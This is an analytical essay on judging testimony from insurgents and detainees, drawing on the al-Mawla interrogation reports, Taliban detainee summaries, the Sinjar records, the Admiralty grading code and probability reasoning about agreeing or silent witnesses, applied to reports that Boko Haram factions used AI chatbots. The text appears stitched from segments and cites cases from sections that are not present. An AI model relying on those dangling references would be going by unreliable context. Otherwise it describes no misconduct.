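American forces in Iraq detained Amir Muhammad Sa'id Abd-al-Rahman al-Mawla in 2008, when he was a deputy governor in the group that became Islamic State. According to The CyberWire, his questioning produced 56 known interrogation reports, and he identified more than 50 people from his own organisation in the first three. The group made him its leader in October 2019.

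The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, published the first three reports in September 2020. Daniel Milton and Muhammad al-`Ubaydi analysed them in *Stepping Out from the Shadows*, and the center also published a discussion among four other specialists about what the documents meant and which questions they left unanswered. Milton analysed a later batch in *The al-Mawla Tactical Interrogation Report Mixtape* (2021). US officials used the records to fill gaps in al-Mawla's biography, according to *Before becoming a terrorist leader, ISIS chief was a prison informer* in The Nation Thailand.

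Milton and al-`Ubaydi cautioned that the claims future Islamic State leader Amir Muhammad al-Mawla made in custody are very difficult to verify. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *From the Editor*, they concluded that common assumptions about him, including his Turkmen ethnicity and his early role in the insurgency, may be wrong. Nobody has publicly settled these questions, and he can no longer answer them because he died in a US raid in February 2022.

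The detainee had different incentives for different parts of his testimony. Christopher Maier, a senior Pentagon official, thought the detainee had informed on others "to save his own neck". If so, he needed to give names that would satisfy his captors, who could look for those people and ask other prisoners about them. His own history was harder to check, and a detainee has good reason to say that he joined late and did little. His list of colleagues is therefore probably more reliable than his account of himself.

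An accurate list of names can still mislead if it leaves people out. Maier also said that al-Mawla had long been hostile to the foreigners in the group. He could have named people he disliked and protected his friends, and every name would still have been correct. If he did, a count of the foreigners he named would reflect his hostility as well as the group's membership.

To test his biography, researchers would need evidence he did not control, such as the group's personnel records or what other prisoners said about him before they knew he would become important. The center published the reports as well as its interpretation of them, so other people can make that comparison if such evidence appears.

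### "State of the Taliban" and 27,000 interrogations

In January 2012, a US-led detention task force at Bagram air base in Afghanistan produced *State of the Taliban* (TF 3-10, 2012), a secret summary of what its prisoners had said. The report draws on more than 27,000 interrogations of over 4,000 people during 2011, or nearly seven each on average. The detainees included civilians as well as Taliban, al-Qaeda and foreign fighters.

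According to the summary, the Taliban increasingly believed that they would win. Detainees described growing popular support and deals with Afghan officials and soldiers. They also said that the ISI, a Pakistani intelligence service, manipulated the Taliban's leaders. Most Taliban expected the war to last only two to 20 days if foreign troops left immediately. The BBC and The Times of London obtained the document and published its main points within weeks. The Christian Science Monitor's *Taliban POWs convinced of victory, says leaked US report on Afghanistan* reported that the document led many analysts to question again whether the military mission was succeeding.

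NATO's spokesman, Jimmie Cummings, told reporters that the document collected detainees' comments "without considering the validity of or motivation behind their reflections", according to NDTV, though he said it might be a fairly representative sample of Taliban opinion. Pakistan called the accusations against it "ridiculous", PRI (2012) reported. The Diplomat's *Mind Games in Afghanistan* (2012) suggested that a Taliban sympathiser, or someone else unhappy with NATO's presence, might have leaked the document to divide the alliance from its neighbours. NATO and Pakistan both had an interest in the matter, and The Diplomat was guessing at the leaker's motives.

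The task force did note that many insurgents had heard rumours of meetings between Taliban leaders and the ISI, but that only the highest-level detainees reported first-hand contact. These detainees gave few details because they feared reprisals against their families. Despite widespread press reports, detainees also provided little evidence that the ISI directly funded or trained the Taliban. The thousands of interviews therefore added little evidence about the meetings with the ISI, because most of the people interviewed were repeating hearsay.

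The task force had documents and photographs, as well as testimony, pointing to cooperation between the Taliban and Afghan forces. It reproduced part of a captured Taliban letter that named a district governor and an intelligence chief as helping to plan an ambush. It also had captured photographs of Taliban fighters riding in the Afghan army's green pickup trucks. The Taliban could have taken the trucks in battle, but the letter and photographs together gave better support than many more interviews would have.

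The interrogators may also have influenced some of the opinions they recorded. The document lists messages about NATO's aims that staff found effective with detainees, and recommends invoking the September 11 attacks because doing so had repeatedly led to "capitulation and compromise". Detainees who had heard such arguments over several sessions later told the same staff what they thought about peace talks. The task force credited its results to rapport-based questioning, but that method does not prevent interrogators from influencing detainees' opinions.

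Later events partly supported the detainees. When the Taliban captured Kabul in August 2021, nine days after taking their first provincial capital of that offensive, much of the Afghan army had surrendered or fled. The detainees had been talking about an immediate withdrawal in 2012, so this was not exactly what they predicted, but they had judged their opponents' weakness well. Their account of relations with al-Qaeda looks less reliable. The document reported that most Taliban leaders had no interest in associating with the group, but in July 2022 an American drone killed al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, at a house in Kabul, almost a year after the Taliban took the city. The leaders' attitudes could have changed in a decade, but Taliban prisoners in 2011 also had a clear reason to tell Americans that the two groups had drifted apart.

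The large number of interviews helped show what Taliban members believed, although captured members may differ from those still fighting. On what the ISI was doing, a few people who had attended the meetings mattered more than everyone else combined. To check each claim, it helps to know how many of the 4,000 had witnessed what was claimed, but the published text never gives that number.

### What the cases have in common

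In all three failures, someone had reason for caution before the claim caused harm. Foreign services had seen the wall, DIA analysts had written down their doubts about al-Libi, and Chaudhry had told other journalists a different story. The people who relied on the testimony either did not hear about the problem or explained it away.

The features that made these accounts convincing were poor guides to the truth. Curveball gave technical detail, and al-Libi used real names. A fabricator passed a polygraph test. Several supposed confirmations also concerned the wrong part of the story, such as pictures of buildings used to support a claim about what was inside them. Someone could make the same mistake by treating proof that a former fighter owned a laptop as proof that a chatbot had improved his bombs.

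Al-Fadl's testimony was more reliable mainly because he described an organisation he had belonged to, and because other insiders and hostile lawyers could challenge him. The Taliban detainees were most accurate about the mood and strength of their own side. It doesn't make sense to give a whole account one grade in any of these cases, because a speaker who was right about his colleagues could still be wrong about himself.

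Publicity can also produce new testimony. Three Iraqi defectors were the original source of reports that al-Qaeda had trained at Salman Pak, a military site near Baghdad. At least one of them had exaggerated his access. Such reports surged after the September 2001 attacks and continued well after American forces captured the site, though a search found no sign of such training. The DIA blamed fabricators and people passing on hearsay about a place that had become famous. News coverage of Juelich's findings could similarly prompt fabricated or secondhand accounts in later interviews in northeast Nigeria.

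These cases cannot show how often such testimony is false. People remember Curveball because his claims helped to justify a war, and Chaudhry because a famous newspaper had to retract his story. Correct testimony usually attracts less attention. Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, ran Iraq's weapons programmes until he defected in 1995. He revealed details of Iraq's earlier work on the nerve agent VX that were new to American intelligence. Iraq then admitted to more of that work, and in 1998 American tests found traces of degraded VX on fragments of an Iraqi warhead. His defection also helped to show that analysts had underestimated Iraq's weapons before 1991. The Silberman-Robb Commission found that this experience made them too ready to explain away evidence against Curveball.

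Selection also works in the other direction, because few false accounts get the scrutiny that exposed Curveball. Investigators could show that he was lying because an army had occupied Iraq, which let them search the sites and interview his former supervisors.

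## How do researchers check what armed group members tell them?

Few researchers can search an armed group's sites or question a speaker's former employer, as investigators eventually did with Curveball, but researchers can test an account in other ways. The weakest checks catch only careless lies, while the strongest can show that an honest witness is mistaken.

Published studies often leave out these checks. John Horgan, a psychologist who studies terrorism, complained in 2013 that people's fascination with interviewing terrorists had led them to over-dramatise it, and he called for an open discussion of what it involves in practice. James Khalil's 2019 guide to interviewing lists the resulting faults. Researchers often accept answers at face value, say too little about how they found their interviewees, and neglect explanations that might matter. Khalil named a United Nations Development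 Programme report, *Journey to Extremism in Africa*, as having several of these faults.

Assuming that every former fighter lies is no better than believing every word, because either way the researcher hasn't tested the account. *Taking Terrorist Accounts of their Motivations Seriously*, an article in *Perspectives on Terrorism*, examines why researchers have been reluctant to interview terrorists and suspicious of what they learn when they do.

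### Checks on a single speaker

Within one interview, a researcher can ask for the same events in a different order, or return an hour later to a name or a date. People who are making up a story as they go tend to contradict themselves, because they have to remember what they said. These methods do little to expose a prepared story like al-Libi's and nothing to expose an honest error, since a fighter who wrongly believes that a chatbot planned a raid will say so every time. The interpreter may also have caused a contradiction, so it is better to ask the speaker about it than to count it against him.

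Analysts sometimes report another kind of consistency, called inter-coder reliability, which is how often two people agree when they sort the same transcripts into categories. Morrison (2020), in *Analyzing Interviews with Terrorists*, quotes a researcher who recalls that critics used to complain about a lack of data and now ask about inter-coder reliability. It is a useful check on the analysts' work, but it doesn't show whether the interviewee told the truth. If an interviewee invents a training course, both analysts will file it under "training", and this will count as agreement.

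Repeat interviews are a stronger check when the interviewee's circumstances have changed between them. If a defector describes an AI unit while he is waiting for officials to release him, and gives the same description a year later, when he has a home and a job, the hope of release no longer explains what he says.

A second interview also has drawbacks. By then the interviewee knows what interests the researcher and may have discussed the first interview with friends. If he adds a detail, he could have remembered it, heard it from someone else or made it up. The researcher can judge this better with notes on which details the interviewee volunteered the first time and which he gave only when prompted.

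Questions that only a participant could answer are a stronger check, because they test whether the speaker was there. A former commander told Juelich that he first saw OpenAI's logo at a training session, and Chow reports that the laptops there came with encryption software already installed. Someone who had only heard about the session might not mention either detail. But these details help only if the interviewer can check them with another attendee or against known facts about the technology. For example, Google called its chatbot Bard until February 2024, so a man who says he used "Gemini" in early 2023 has the date wrong or is using the later name. Either mistake is innocent, but an assessor would want to know about it before relying on his dates.

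Details also lose their value for checking testimony once they are public, and those about the projector, the logo and the foreign trainers have been public since July 2026. Police often keep a few facts about a crime out of the press for this reason. Researchers who have interviewed former Boko Haram members could also withhold some details and share them privately with colleagues who plan later interviews.

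### Comparing ranks, units and rivals

Witnesses in different positions should give different accounts of the same arrangement. If a faction had an AI unit, a technician should be able to describe the work, a commander should remember asking for advice, and an ordinary fighter might know only that questions went up and answers came back. When the three accounts fit together without repeating one another, they are harder to explain as gossip. If the ordinary fighter describes the technician's work in the technician's words, he probably heard about it from someone else.

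Agreement between units is weaker evidence when the units had a common source. HSToday reports that one ISWAP session brought together leaders and selected fighters from across the faction's territory. Commanders from distant camps could therefore give matching accounts of how every unit was supposed to use AI because they had all attended that session. Their agreement would be good evidence about the session, but a researcher would have to ask each commander about his own camp to learn what happened there afterwards.

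Members of rival groups are less likely to have heard the same talk or learned the same official story. But Boko Haram's factions are less separate than their enmity suggests, because many JAS fighters joined ISWAP after JAS's leader, Abubakar Shekau, died during an ISWAP attack in 2021. An interviewee who has served in both might carry a story from one to the other, though he could also be the best available witness because he can compare them at first hand. Researchers need to know where and when he served.

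Researchers also have reason to check whether an interviewee has really left the group. *Boko Haram's intelligence networks fuel its deadly resurgence*, from the African security think tank ISS, reports that in 2019 several fighters posed as demobilised men to enter a camp at Mora, in Cameroon, where a regional force was holding repentant fighters. They gathered information about the force and escaped. Infiltrators like these could agree on a story beforehand.

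Perfect agreement between witnesses can be a bad sign, because honest witnesses forget and misjudge things independently. If each has an 80% chance of remembering the right month, all five will get it right only about a third of the time. If all five agree on the month, the number of laptops and the colour of the tent, that suggests they have compared notes, or that an interpreter or researcher has tidied up their answers. Agreement on the main events with scattered disagreement over details looks more natural, though careful liars could imitate that too. How much such agreement should raise an assessor's confidence depends partly on how the assessor grades each source.

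### Comparing accounts with recorded events

Event data are lists of attacks, with dates, places and casualties, that researchers compile from news reports, official statements and local contacts. They can contradict even a speaker whose account is consistent, because the information comes from other people.

One former fighter describes sending 200 men into a battle and losing 60, which outsiders would probably have noticed. If he can give the place and season, a researcher can look for the battle, bearing in mind that armies and insurgents often misstate casualties. The Decoder adds to the motorcycle story that 18 fighters died practising the jump and eight managed it, which would be harder to confirm. Deaths in a training area under the group's control may never appear on any list, but people who lived in the camp would remember 18 burials, even if they knew nothing about AI. The figure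 reflects badly on the group, which makes it more believable than a boast. It also seems inconsistent with another former fighter's remark that AI spares people deadly trial and error.

Event data are most useful for checking the order in which things happened. Interviewees date the first AI training to around 2023. If records showed ISWAP attacking successfully in small, coordinated units in 2021, AI could not have taught it that tactic, even if its commanders remember otherwise. If small-unit attacks became common only after the training, AI would remain one possible cause among several.

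The recent attacks could have many causes. ISS counted more than 200 ISWAP attacks, with at least 500 deaths, after the group began an offensive in early 2025. Former fighters told ISS that field commanders, who each lead around 400 men, send several people into a target community days before an assault to gather information. Better spying could produce better-coordinated attacks, which an assessor might credit to AI. Khalil accuses researchers of overlooking this kind of alternative explanation, and interviewers who ask only about AI are unlikely to hear about it.

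Researchers can learn little from event data about how a group prepared. ISS reports that Cameroon's army shot down three ISWAP reconnaissance drones on 11 May 2025. This confirms that the group was flying drones, but the wreckage would not show whether its technicians had asked a chatbot for help.

### The Sinjar records

A group's own documents can be a better check on how it was organised, because members wrote them for internal use before any researcher or interrogator asked. The best-known test uses forms that al-Qaeda's Iraqi affiliates kept on foreign recruits who entered Iraq between August 2006 and August 2007. Coalition forces captured the forms in October 2007 near Sinjar, close to the Syrian border. The forms recorded details such as each recruit's home town, occupation, recruiter and intended role.

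In late 2007 the Combating Terrorism Center published *Al-Qa'ida's Foreign Fighters in Iraq*, a first analysis of 606 forms by Felter and Fishman, along with translations. The center's 2008 report, *Bombers, Bank Accounts, and Bleedout*, reduced the total to 590 after further work on duplicates. Of the 576 forms that gave a nationality, 41% were for Saudis, which fitted earlier studies that found Saudis were the largest group of foreign fighters in Iraq. Libyans made up 19%, although no earlier study had put them above 4%.

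The mix of nationalities in prison was closer to what the earlier studies had found. In April 2008 American forces were holding 251 foreigners at Camp Bucca in Iraq, and only nine were Libyan. If Libyans had made up the same share of the prisoners as of the forms, there would have been about 48. The centre suggested that some prisoners had probably been there for years, since before Libyans began arriving in large numbers. It also suggested that fewer Libyans lived to be captured because they became suicide bombers unusually often.

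Felter and Fishman's figures allow a rough test of the second reason. Of the 389 recruits whose forms gave an intended role, 61 (16%) were Libyan. Without the 217 listed as suicide bombers, 172 remain, of whom nine (5%) were Libyan. That is close to the 3.6% at Camp Bucca, so the bombers' deaths could account for most of the gap. The test assumes that recruits took the roles listed on their forms and that the prisoners came from the same movement. The second assumption is doubtful for some prisoners, because the prison held at least 18 foreigners who were Shia, Christian or Hindu, and al-Qaeda is Sunni.

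A researcher who interviewed all 251 prisoners would therefore have badly underestimated the Libyans, even if every man had told the truth. Interviews with former Boko Haram members could miss dead bomb-makers in the same way. They could also miss the staff of an AI unit, who worked well behind the front line and may have had fewer chances to surrender than ordinary fighters.

Felter and Fishman also compared fighters' own accounts with the forms. A young Saudi captured in Iraq and a Palestinian who had gone there to train recruits both described crossing from the Syrian region of Dayr al-Zawr to the Iraqi town of al-Qa'im. The forms partly supported this, since about a third of the Syrians who listed a home town came from Dayr al-Zawr. But the troops found the forms much further north, and Felter and Fishman concluded that the smuggling route had probably moved. Even if the two men described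 their own route correctly, their accounts could have misled anyone who used them to watch the border in 2007. Accounts of AI use that end in 2024 could also be accurate but out of date.

The forms gave less support to a claim by a serving leader, Abu Umar al-Baghdadi, the reputed head of al-Qaeda's Iraqi organisation. In December 2007 he said that the organisation was almost entirely Iraqi and had only 200 foreign fighters. His number could still have been right if some 600 recruits had arrived over a year and most had died or left. But the forms undermined the impression he wanted to give, of a local movement with little need of foreigners.

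### The Islamic State files, and why documents need checking too

*The Caliphate's Global Workforce* (Dodwell, Milton and Rassler, 2016) analyses a larger collection of over 4,600 unique Islamic State personnel records, mostly from early 2013 to late 2014. The Combating Terrorism Center called it the largest public cache of the group's own documents at the time. According to NBC Bay Area, the recruits came from 71 countries, were better educated than expected, and were largely uninterested in suicide missions. HSToday's *The Islamic State's Veterans* reports that 9.6% said they had fought in an earlier jihad.

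That figure is also testimony, because recruits supplied the answers. A man might have claimed experience to gain rank, or hidden it because he had fought for a rival. But the people he was answering could test him in training and punish him for lying, so his reasons for lying differed from a detainee's. If a former recruit tells a court that he went to Syria to do aid work but his form lists him as a fighter, the discrepancy is useful because the two audiences wanted to hear different things.

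Documents in the Sinjar collection can mislead in several ways. More than half of the recruits who gave a role were listed as suicide bombers, but Felter and Fishman could not tell whether the recruits or an administrator had chosen that role. Some recruits had also signed contracts to carry out a suicide attack. A few of these contracts said that breaking them would mean immediate divorce, so the signatures on them are poor evidence of what the men wanted. Of the 87 forms that mentioned experience, 11 listed "computers", the most common entry, and recruits may have hoped that it would get them safer work. The group's leaders also demanded regular accounts from their subordinates, probably because of theft, and anyone who was stealing had good reason to falsify them.

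Documents can also be incomplete or hard to authenticate. Only about 200 of the Sinjar forms gave an arrival date, and none of those dates fell in March or April 2007. The smuggling network may have broken down in those months, or someone may have lost the paperwork. The centre would not vouch for the records' authenticity beyond confirming that the US government had authorised their release. The Islamic State files reached it through NBC News, which got them from a Syrian defector. He said he had stolen them on a flash drive from a senior commander, so the case for trusting the files depended partly on his own account.

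Researchers can compare collections with different origins. War on the Rocks' *Beyond Syria and Iraq, the Islamic State's HR Files Illuminate Dangerous Trends* compares the Islamic State files with five other samples of foreign fighters, gathered in different years and at different collection points. A pattern that appears in most of them is less likely to be an artifact of one group's form or one army's prison.

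The Camp Bucca comparison was between a collection of forms and a prison population. Matching each man's form to his own account would reveal more, but that requires names, which some interviewers, such as ICSVE's Anne Speckhard, never record. These interviewers could partly make up for this by asking for facts that a form would also contain, such as the month of joining and the job assigned, if these would not identify the speaker.

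### Testing whether both factions had AI units

Former members told Juelich that ISWAP and JAS had each set up specialist AI units. This combines three claims: that certain people had the job of consulting chatbots, that they formed a unit and were not just engineers who happened to use a phone, and that this happened in both factions.

Some outside evidence makes the claim plausible. ISS reports that both factions have specialised services with designated units, including a police service that also gathers information, and that foreign trainers have visited the Lake Chad islands. An ISWAP video released in December 2024 shows a foreigner teaching fighters to use heavy weapons. But none of this evidence concerns AI, and fighters who saw foreigners arrive for a weapons course might later have mistaken them for the AI trainers everyone talked about. ISS drew on interviews with former fighters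 and listed the factions' technology, including drones, satellite phones and WhatsApp, but did not mention chatbots. The fighters may not have known about them, or ISS may not have asked.

A fuller test would involve people in several positions, and begin with questions that do not mention AI.

| Person | Question | Record that could support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Former member of the unit | Who gave you this job, and what did you do before it? | A staff list, pay sheet or letter of appointment |
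| Commander outside the unit | When did advice reach you too late, or turn out to be wrong? Who sent it? | A written request or reply |
| Ordinary fighter | When your team had a technical problem, who took the question away and who brought the answer? | Messages on a captured phone |
| Cook, guard or electrician | How many people worked in that room, and what equipment needed power? | Purchases of food, panels or batteries |
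| Someone who handled money | What did the group pay for every month outside Nigeria? | Expense reports |
| Person who served in both factions | Who did this work in the other faction? | Staff lists from both |

Low-ranking members such as cooks and electricians can be more useful witnesses than their rank suggests. Someone who cooked for the JAS unit of 23, or repaired its solar panels, could confirm its size, would have no reason to boast about its work, and might never have heard the word "chatbot". Someone who handled money could help check another part of the claim. ASIS International reports that Islamic State supplied ISWAP with paid subscriptions and laptops and taught some of the classes online, so there should have been payments and messages between the two groups, and provider logs and court files might also contain traces of them.

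Captured paperwork would be the best evidence that a unit existed, if its date and origin were clear. Islamic State kept such paperwork, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *Newly Released ISIS Files* examines a longer version of its personnel form. ISWAP belongs to the same network but may not have kept records as carefully. Researchers would still need to compare a staff list with testimony, because a commander could invent a unit on paper to impress his superiors or get laptops from them.

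The researcher should decide before the first interview what would count against the claim. Denials from ordinary fighters would count for little because access was restricted. Denials from commanders and technicians would count for more if they served in the right camps in 2024, talked freely about equally secret work such as drones, and said that engineers answered their questions from memory or manuals. A complete set of pay sheets for the period that listed the media team, the medics and the workshops but no AI staff would be stronger evidence still.

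The evidence could also support the claim for only one faction. ISWAP's technicians, cooks and paperwork might all indicate a unit, while the same sources for JAS indicate two engineers sharing a phone. The researcher should then report the JAS account as informal use. The JAS commander's figure of 23 would need another explanation, such as a workshop where everyone repaired equipment and only a few people used AI.

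## How can agreement between witnesses be turned into a degree of confidence?

Intelligence officers have long graded what informants tell them. Their best-known scheme is the Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence devised around the time of the Second World War and NATO later adopted. An officer gives each report a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the information.

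| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

In *STANAG 2511*, Dragos reproduces NATO's 2003 definitions. Under these, officers independently judge the letter (the source's reliability) and the number (the information's credibility), so when a usually reliable source reports something nobody can assess, the rating is B6.

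The code suits a regular informant better than a defector. The letter depends on how accurate a source's past reports were, and a new source gets an F regardless of what he saw. The number depends largely on whether the information fits earlier reporting. In 2025, when public assessments still described African groups' use of AI as unsophisticated, an eyewitness account of a specialist AI unit might have received F4. A rumour about AI-edited propaganda could have received F3, because it matched what people already believed.

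Neither grade records whether the speaker witnessed the events they describe. Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, who study how intelligence analysts make judgements, criticised NATO's standard in 2019 for failing to separate first-hand from second-hand sources, according to *From Unreliable Sources*, an essay on the logic of intelligence reports.

### Do officers keep the letter and the number apart?

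Raters mostly don't judge a source's reliability (a letter) separately from a report's accuracy (a number). Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, summarises a 1968 study by Baker, McKendry and Mace of reports from a US Army field exercise. Fewer than half of the reports carried both ratings. Among those that did, 87% had matching positions on the two scales, such as A1 or C3, and B2 alone accounted for 74%. In a follow-up, officers on an intelligence course differed from the school's answer about 15% of the time on the letter and 49% of the time on the number. A flow chart meant to help them choose the right rating made no difference.

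Samet then tested 37 Army captains who were finishing an intelligence course. About a quarter treated the scales as independent, while the rest assumed that a report with a good letter would usually have a good number too. When the captains judged whether a report was true, the number influenced them much more than the letter. When they turned the grades into probabilities, each captain was fairly consistent, but different captains gave the same grade very different probabilities.

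The letter for a source's reliability and the number for a report's credibility can reasonably match to some extent, since reliable people tend to send true reports. But if an officer chooses the number by looking at the letter, a reader who sees B2 will think that two judgements support the report when there was only one. Mandel, Irwin and colleagues reported in 2023 that analysts gave less stable answers when the two grades conflicted, as in A5, but a later test of 74 Canadian and British analysts, which used a different scoring method, did not reproduce the effect.

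Samet also asked whether a rating of 1 always deserves more confidence than a 2, since a few sources can "confirm" one another by repeating the same improbable story. NATO's definition of a 1 requires certainty that the information comes from a different source. Officers can misjudge whether it does, as they did with the reports that seemed to support Curveball.

### What one witness is worth

Samet suggested replacing both grades with a single probability that the report is true. Probability theory has a rule for calculating it from a prior and a likelihood ratio. The prior is the probability the assessor gave the claim before hearing the witness. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the witness would be to make the statement if it were true than if it were false. *From Unreliable Sources* treats the code's letter as roughly the likelihood and its number as roughly the prior,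 and criticizes the code for listing the two without combining them.

The figures in the following examples are invented. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a faction had a specialist AI unit, and a former commander says that it did. The assessor believes the commander would certainly say so if the unit had existed, and that there is a 25% chance he would say so if it had not, perhaps out of pride or because he misunderstood the question. The likelihood ratio is 100% ÷ 25% = 4.

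To see what this does to the 20%, imagine 100 such factions with one commander from each. Twenty factions had a unit, and their commanders all say so. Eighty did not, but a quarter of their commanders, another 20, claim one anyway. That makes 40 claims, of which half are true, so the assessor's confidence rises from 20% to 50%. The same calculation in odds is

odds after the testimony = odds before × likelihood ratio = (20/80) × 4 = 1,

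which is an even chance.

A likelihood ratio compares how likely a witness is to make a claim if it is true with how likely he is to make it if it is false, so it doesn't measure his honesty. A commander who tells every visitor that his group had the latest technology has a ratio close to 1, because he would say it either way. His statement barely moves the estimate, even when it is true. A cautious technician who rarely talks and almost never invents anything might mention the unit 30% of the time if it existed and 2% of the time if it did not, which gives a ratio of 15.

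The ratio also changes from claim to claim. The same commander's testimony could have a ratio of 4 when he describes his own unit and a ratio near 1 when he describes a rival's, which he knows only from gossip. The Admiralty code would still rate his reliability with the same letter in both cases.

### Ten witnesses, and one story they all heard

If nine more commanders independently say the same thing, the assessor can multiply the ratios. Two witnesses give 4 × 4 = 16, which raises the probability from 20% to 80%. Ten give 4¹⁰, or about a million, so the assessor can be nearly certain.

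Now suppose there is a 5% chance that all ten would repeat the same false story. Their leader might have boasted about an AI unit at a meeting they all attended, or they might have talked it over after they escaped together. This would happen in four of the 80 factions without a unit. The assessor would hear ten matching accounts from those four and from the 20 factions with a unit, so the probability that the claim is true is 20 ÷ 24, or about 83%.

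Testimony from an eleventh commander who heard the same boast adds no evidence, because he will repeat it too. If there is a probability *s* that all the witnesses would give the same false account, their combined likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 ÷ *s*. If *s* is 5%, the limit is 20.

| Commanders who agree | Confidence if they are independent | Confidence with a 5% chance of a shared false story |
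|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 73% |
| 3 | 94% | 81% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 83% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 83% |

In the last column, each commander still has a 25% overall chance of making a false claim, but 5 percentage points of that come from the shared story. The first three witnesses give the assessor most of the confidence this group can provide.

A witness from outside the group helps far more. Suppose a trader who supplied the camp but never met the commanders also describes the unit, and his ratio is 4. He would support all 20 true cases but only one of the four false ones. Confidence would rise from 83% to 20 ÷ 21, or about 95%, which is higher than another fifty commanders could raise it.

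*From Unreliable Sources* defines witnesses as independent if no information passed between them, even if one affected the other in some other way. For example, a defector who agrees to be interviewed because he hears that a friend has already talked can still be independent, provided nobody told him what the friend said.

Witnesses who have had no contact can also agree because they want the same thing. In the essay's example, the losing side in a civil war hopes for foreign help, so its members all tell outsiders that the enemy is weak. Maronite sources gave Israeli intelligence such assurances before Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982. Similarly, defectors who each conclude that a visiting researcher wants to hear about AI could separately make the same false claim. Using several unconnected brokers would not prevent this.

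### When everyone agrees

The 83% is a best case because it assumes that every commander would mention a real unit. Some would probably forget it or be afraid to mention it. If honest witnesses sometimes leave out true things, perfect agreement can count against the claim.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculated this for police line-ups. Based on published experiments, they assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time, a ratio of about 4, almost the same as in the invented example. They also assumed that one line-up in a hundred is so badly run that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect whether or not he is guilty. Under these assumptions, if the suspect is 50% likely to be guilty before anyone testifies, unanimous witnesses can never bring confidence to 95%, however many there are.

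Ten honest witnesses would all pick out a guilty man in only about one line-up in 700, so when all ten do pick the same man, a biased line-up is the more likely explanation. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, confidence in his guilt is highest when five witnesses agree, and agreement among ten is weaker evidence than agreement among three.

A reply on a Columbia University statistics blog, also titled *Too good to be true*, objected that the paper contained no data on real line-ups and that people were too willing to apply its mathematics to them. The objection is fair, because Gunn and colleagues assumed that a line-up is either sound or biased for every witness, whereas police may handle some witnesses well and others badly. One reader of the blog added that witnesses can share an error without any misconduct, since a striking face can mislead everyone.

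In an interview study, the wording of the questions could do the same. If a researcher asks directly about AI units, one would expect near-unanimous agreement whether or not the units existed. If ten men all bring up the unit unprompted, an assessor should ask what they had heard about the study beforehand.

Gunn and colleagues also considered errors that are more common when the claim is true. In their analysis, if 80% of the misleading cases occur when the claim is true, confidence settles at 80% rather than 50%. A leader is probably more likely to boast about an AI unit if he has at least a couple of men using a chatbot. A shared story may therefore still be some evidence of AI use, though much weaker evidence of a unit.

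### Does agreement make each witness more believable?

Sources disagree about this. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to this kind of reasoning, gives an example in which three equally trustworthy witnesses each report the colour of a ball drawn from a box. Two say white and one says black. The resulting probability is 83% that each of the first two really saw white and 76% that the third really saw black. Agreement raises confidence in each of the witnesses who agree.

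*From Unreliable Sources* treats it as a fallacy to trust one witness more because another agrees, since one witness's accuracy does not depend on what another says. It adds that hostile services exploit this mistake by planting several bad sources that vouch for one another.

Both can be right. In the ball example, the witnesses make errors independently, so a match between them is a reason to think that each told the truth on this occasion. It does not follow that either is reliable in general, and if they share a source, the assessor learns nothing about either from the match. An assessor who trusts two former fighters more because their accounts agree should not then use that added trust to count the agreement as stronger evidence.

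The value of agreement also depends on what the witnesses agree about. *From Unreliable Sources* gives the example of two informants who each guess a seven-digit number. If they give the same number without having talked to each other or heard it elsewhere, the chance of coincidence is one in ten million, so even two poor sources are enough. If the question is yes-or-no and each informant would say "yes" half the time by chance, seven must all say "yes" to bring the chance of accidental agreement below 1%.

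Agreement between witnesses is stronger evidence when the question has many possible answers. Ten people who answer yes to "Did your group use AI?" may be weaker evidence than two people who have had no contact and name the same disused clinic when asked "What was the room used for before the unit moved in?" But detail helps only when a second, independent witness gives the same detail. When only one person is speaking, an elaborate story is less probable than a simple one, because more things have to be true at once.

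### How silence counts

A person's silence also has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that they would say nothing if the claim were true divided by the probability if it were false.

Suppose the evidence so far leaves an even chance that a faction had an AI unit. A researcher asks another commander who served there in 2024 how his men solved technical problems. Assume such a commander would mention a unit 70% of the time if it existed and 10% of the time if it did not. His silence is 30% likely if there was a unit and 90% likely if there was none, a ratio of one-third, so confidence drops from 50% to 25%. A second silent commander, independent of the first, lowers it to 10%.

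If only trusted staff could reach the unit, an ordinary fighter might mention it 5% of the time if it existed and, through rumour, 4% of the time if it did not. His silence has a ratio of 95 ÷ 96, which leaves confidence just below 50%. Silence from ten such fighters would lower it only to about 47%, a much smaller drop than one commander caused.

An assessor needs to establish which witnesses were in a position to know about the alleged misuse. The fact that 17 interviewees did not discuss AI and explosives with Juelich would mean little if they were all cooks and drivers, but more if they included a bomb-maker who had never seen a chatbot.

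A witness with access may still be afraid to speak. Someone who worked in the unit and expects prison for it might admit to it only 10% of the time. He would then stay silent 90% of the time if the unit existed, compared with about 100% if it did not, so the assessor learns almost nothing from his silence, even though he was the best-placed witness.

A researcher can also mistake one kind of silence for another. If nobody asked, the silence carries almost no weight. A guard's "I don't know" is consistent with the group having used AI or not, whereas a technician who says "we had engineers for that" has given a rival explanation. If their old leader ordered commanders never to discuss the unit, the silence of five is no better evidence than the silence of one, because they aren't independent witnesses. For the same reason, ten commanders who repeat a boast are no better than a few.

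### Why the figures do not carry over to uplift

The ratio of 4 was for a commander describing a unit he could see, so it does not apply to uplift, which he could only infer.

Suppose a group's results improved after it began using chatbots. If AI caused the improvement, a member might say so 90% of the time. If experience caused it, he might still credit AI 75% of the time, because he saw the victories follow the tool's arrival. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so one such statement raises a 20% prior that AI was the cause only to 23%. The former fighter whom the Washington Examiner quotes as telling Juelich that "AI gives you accuracy" could have said it in either case.

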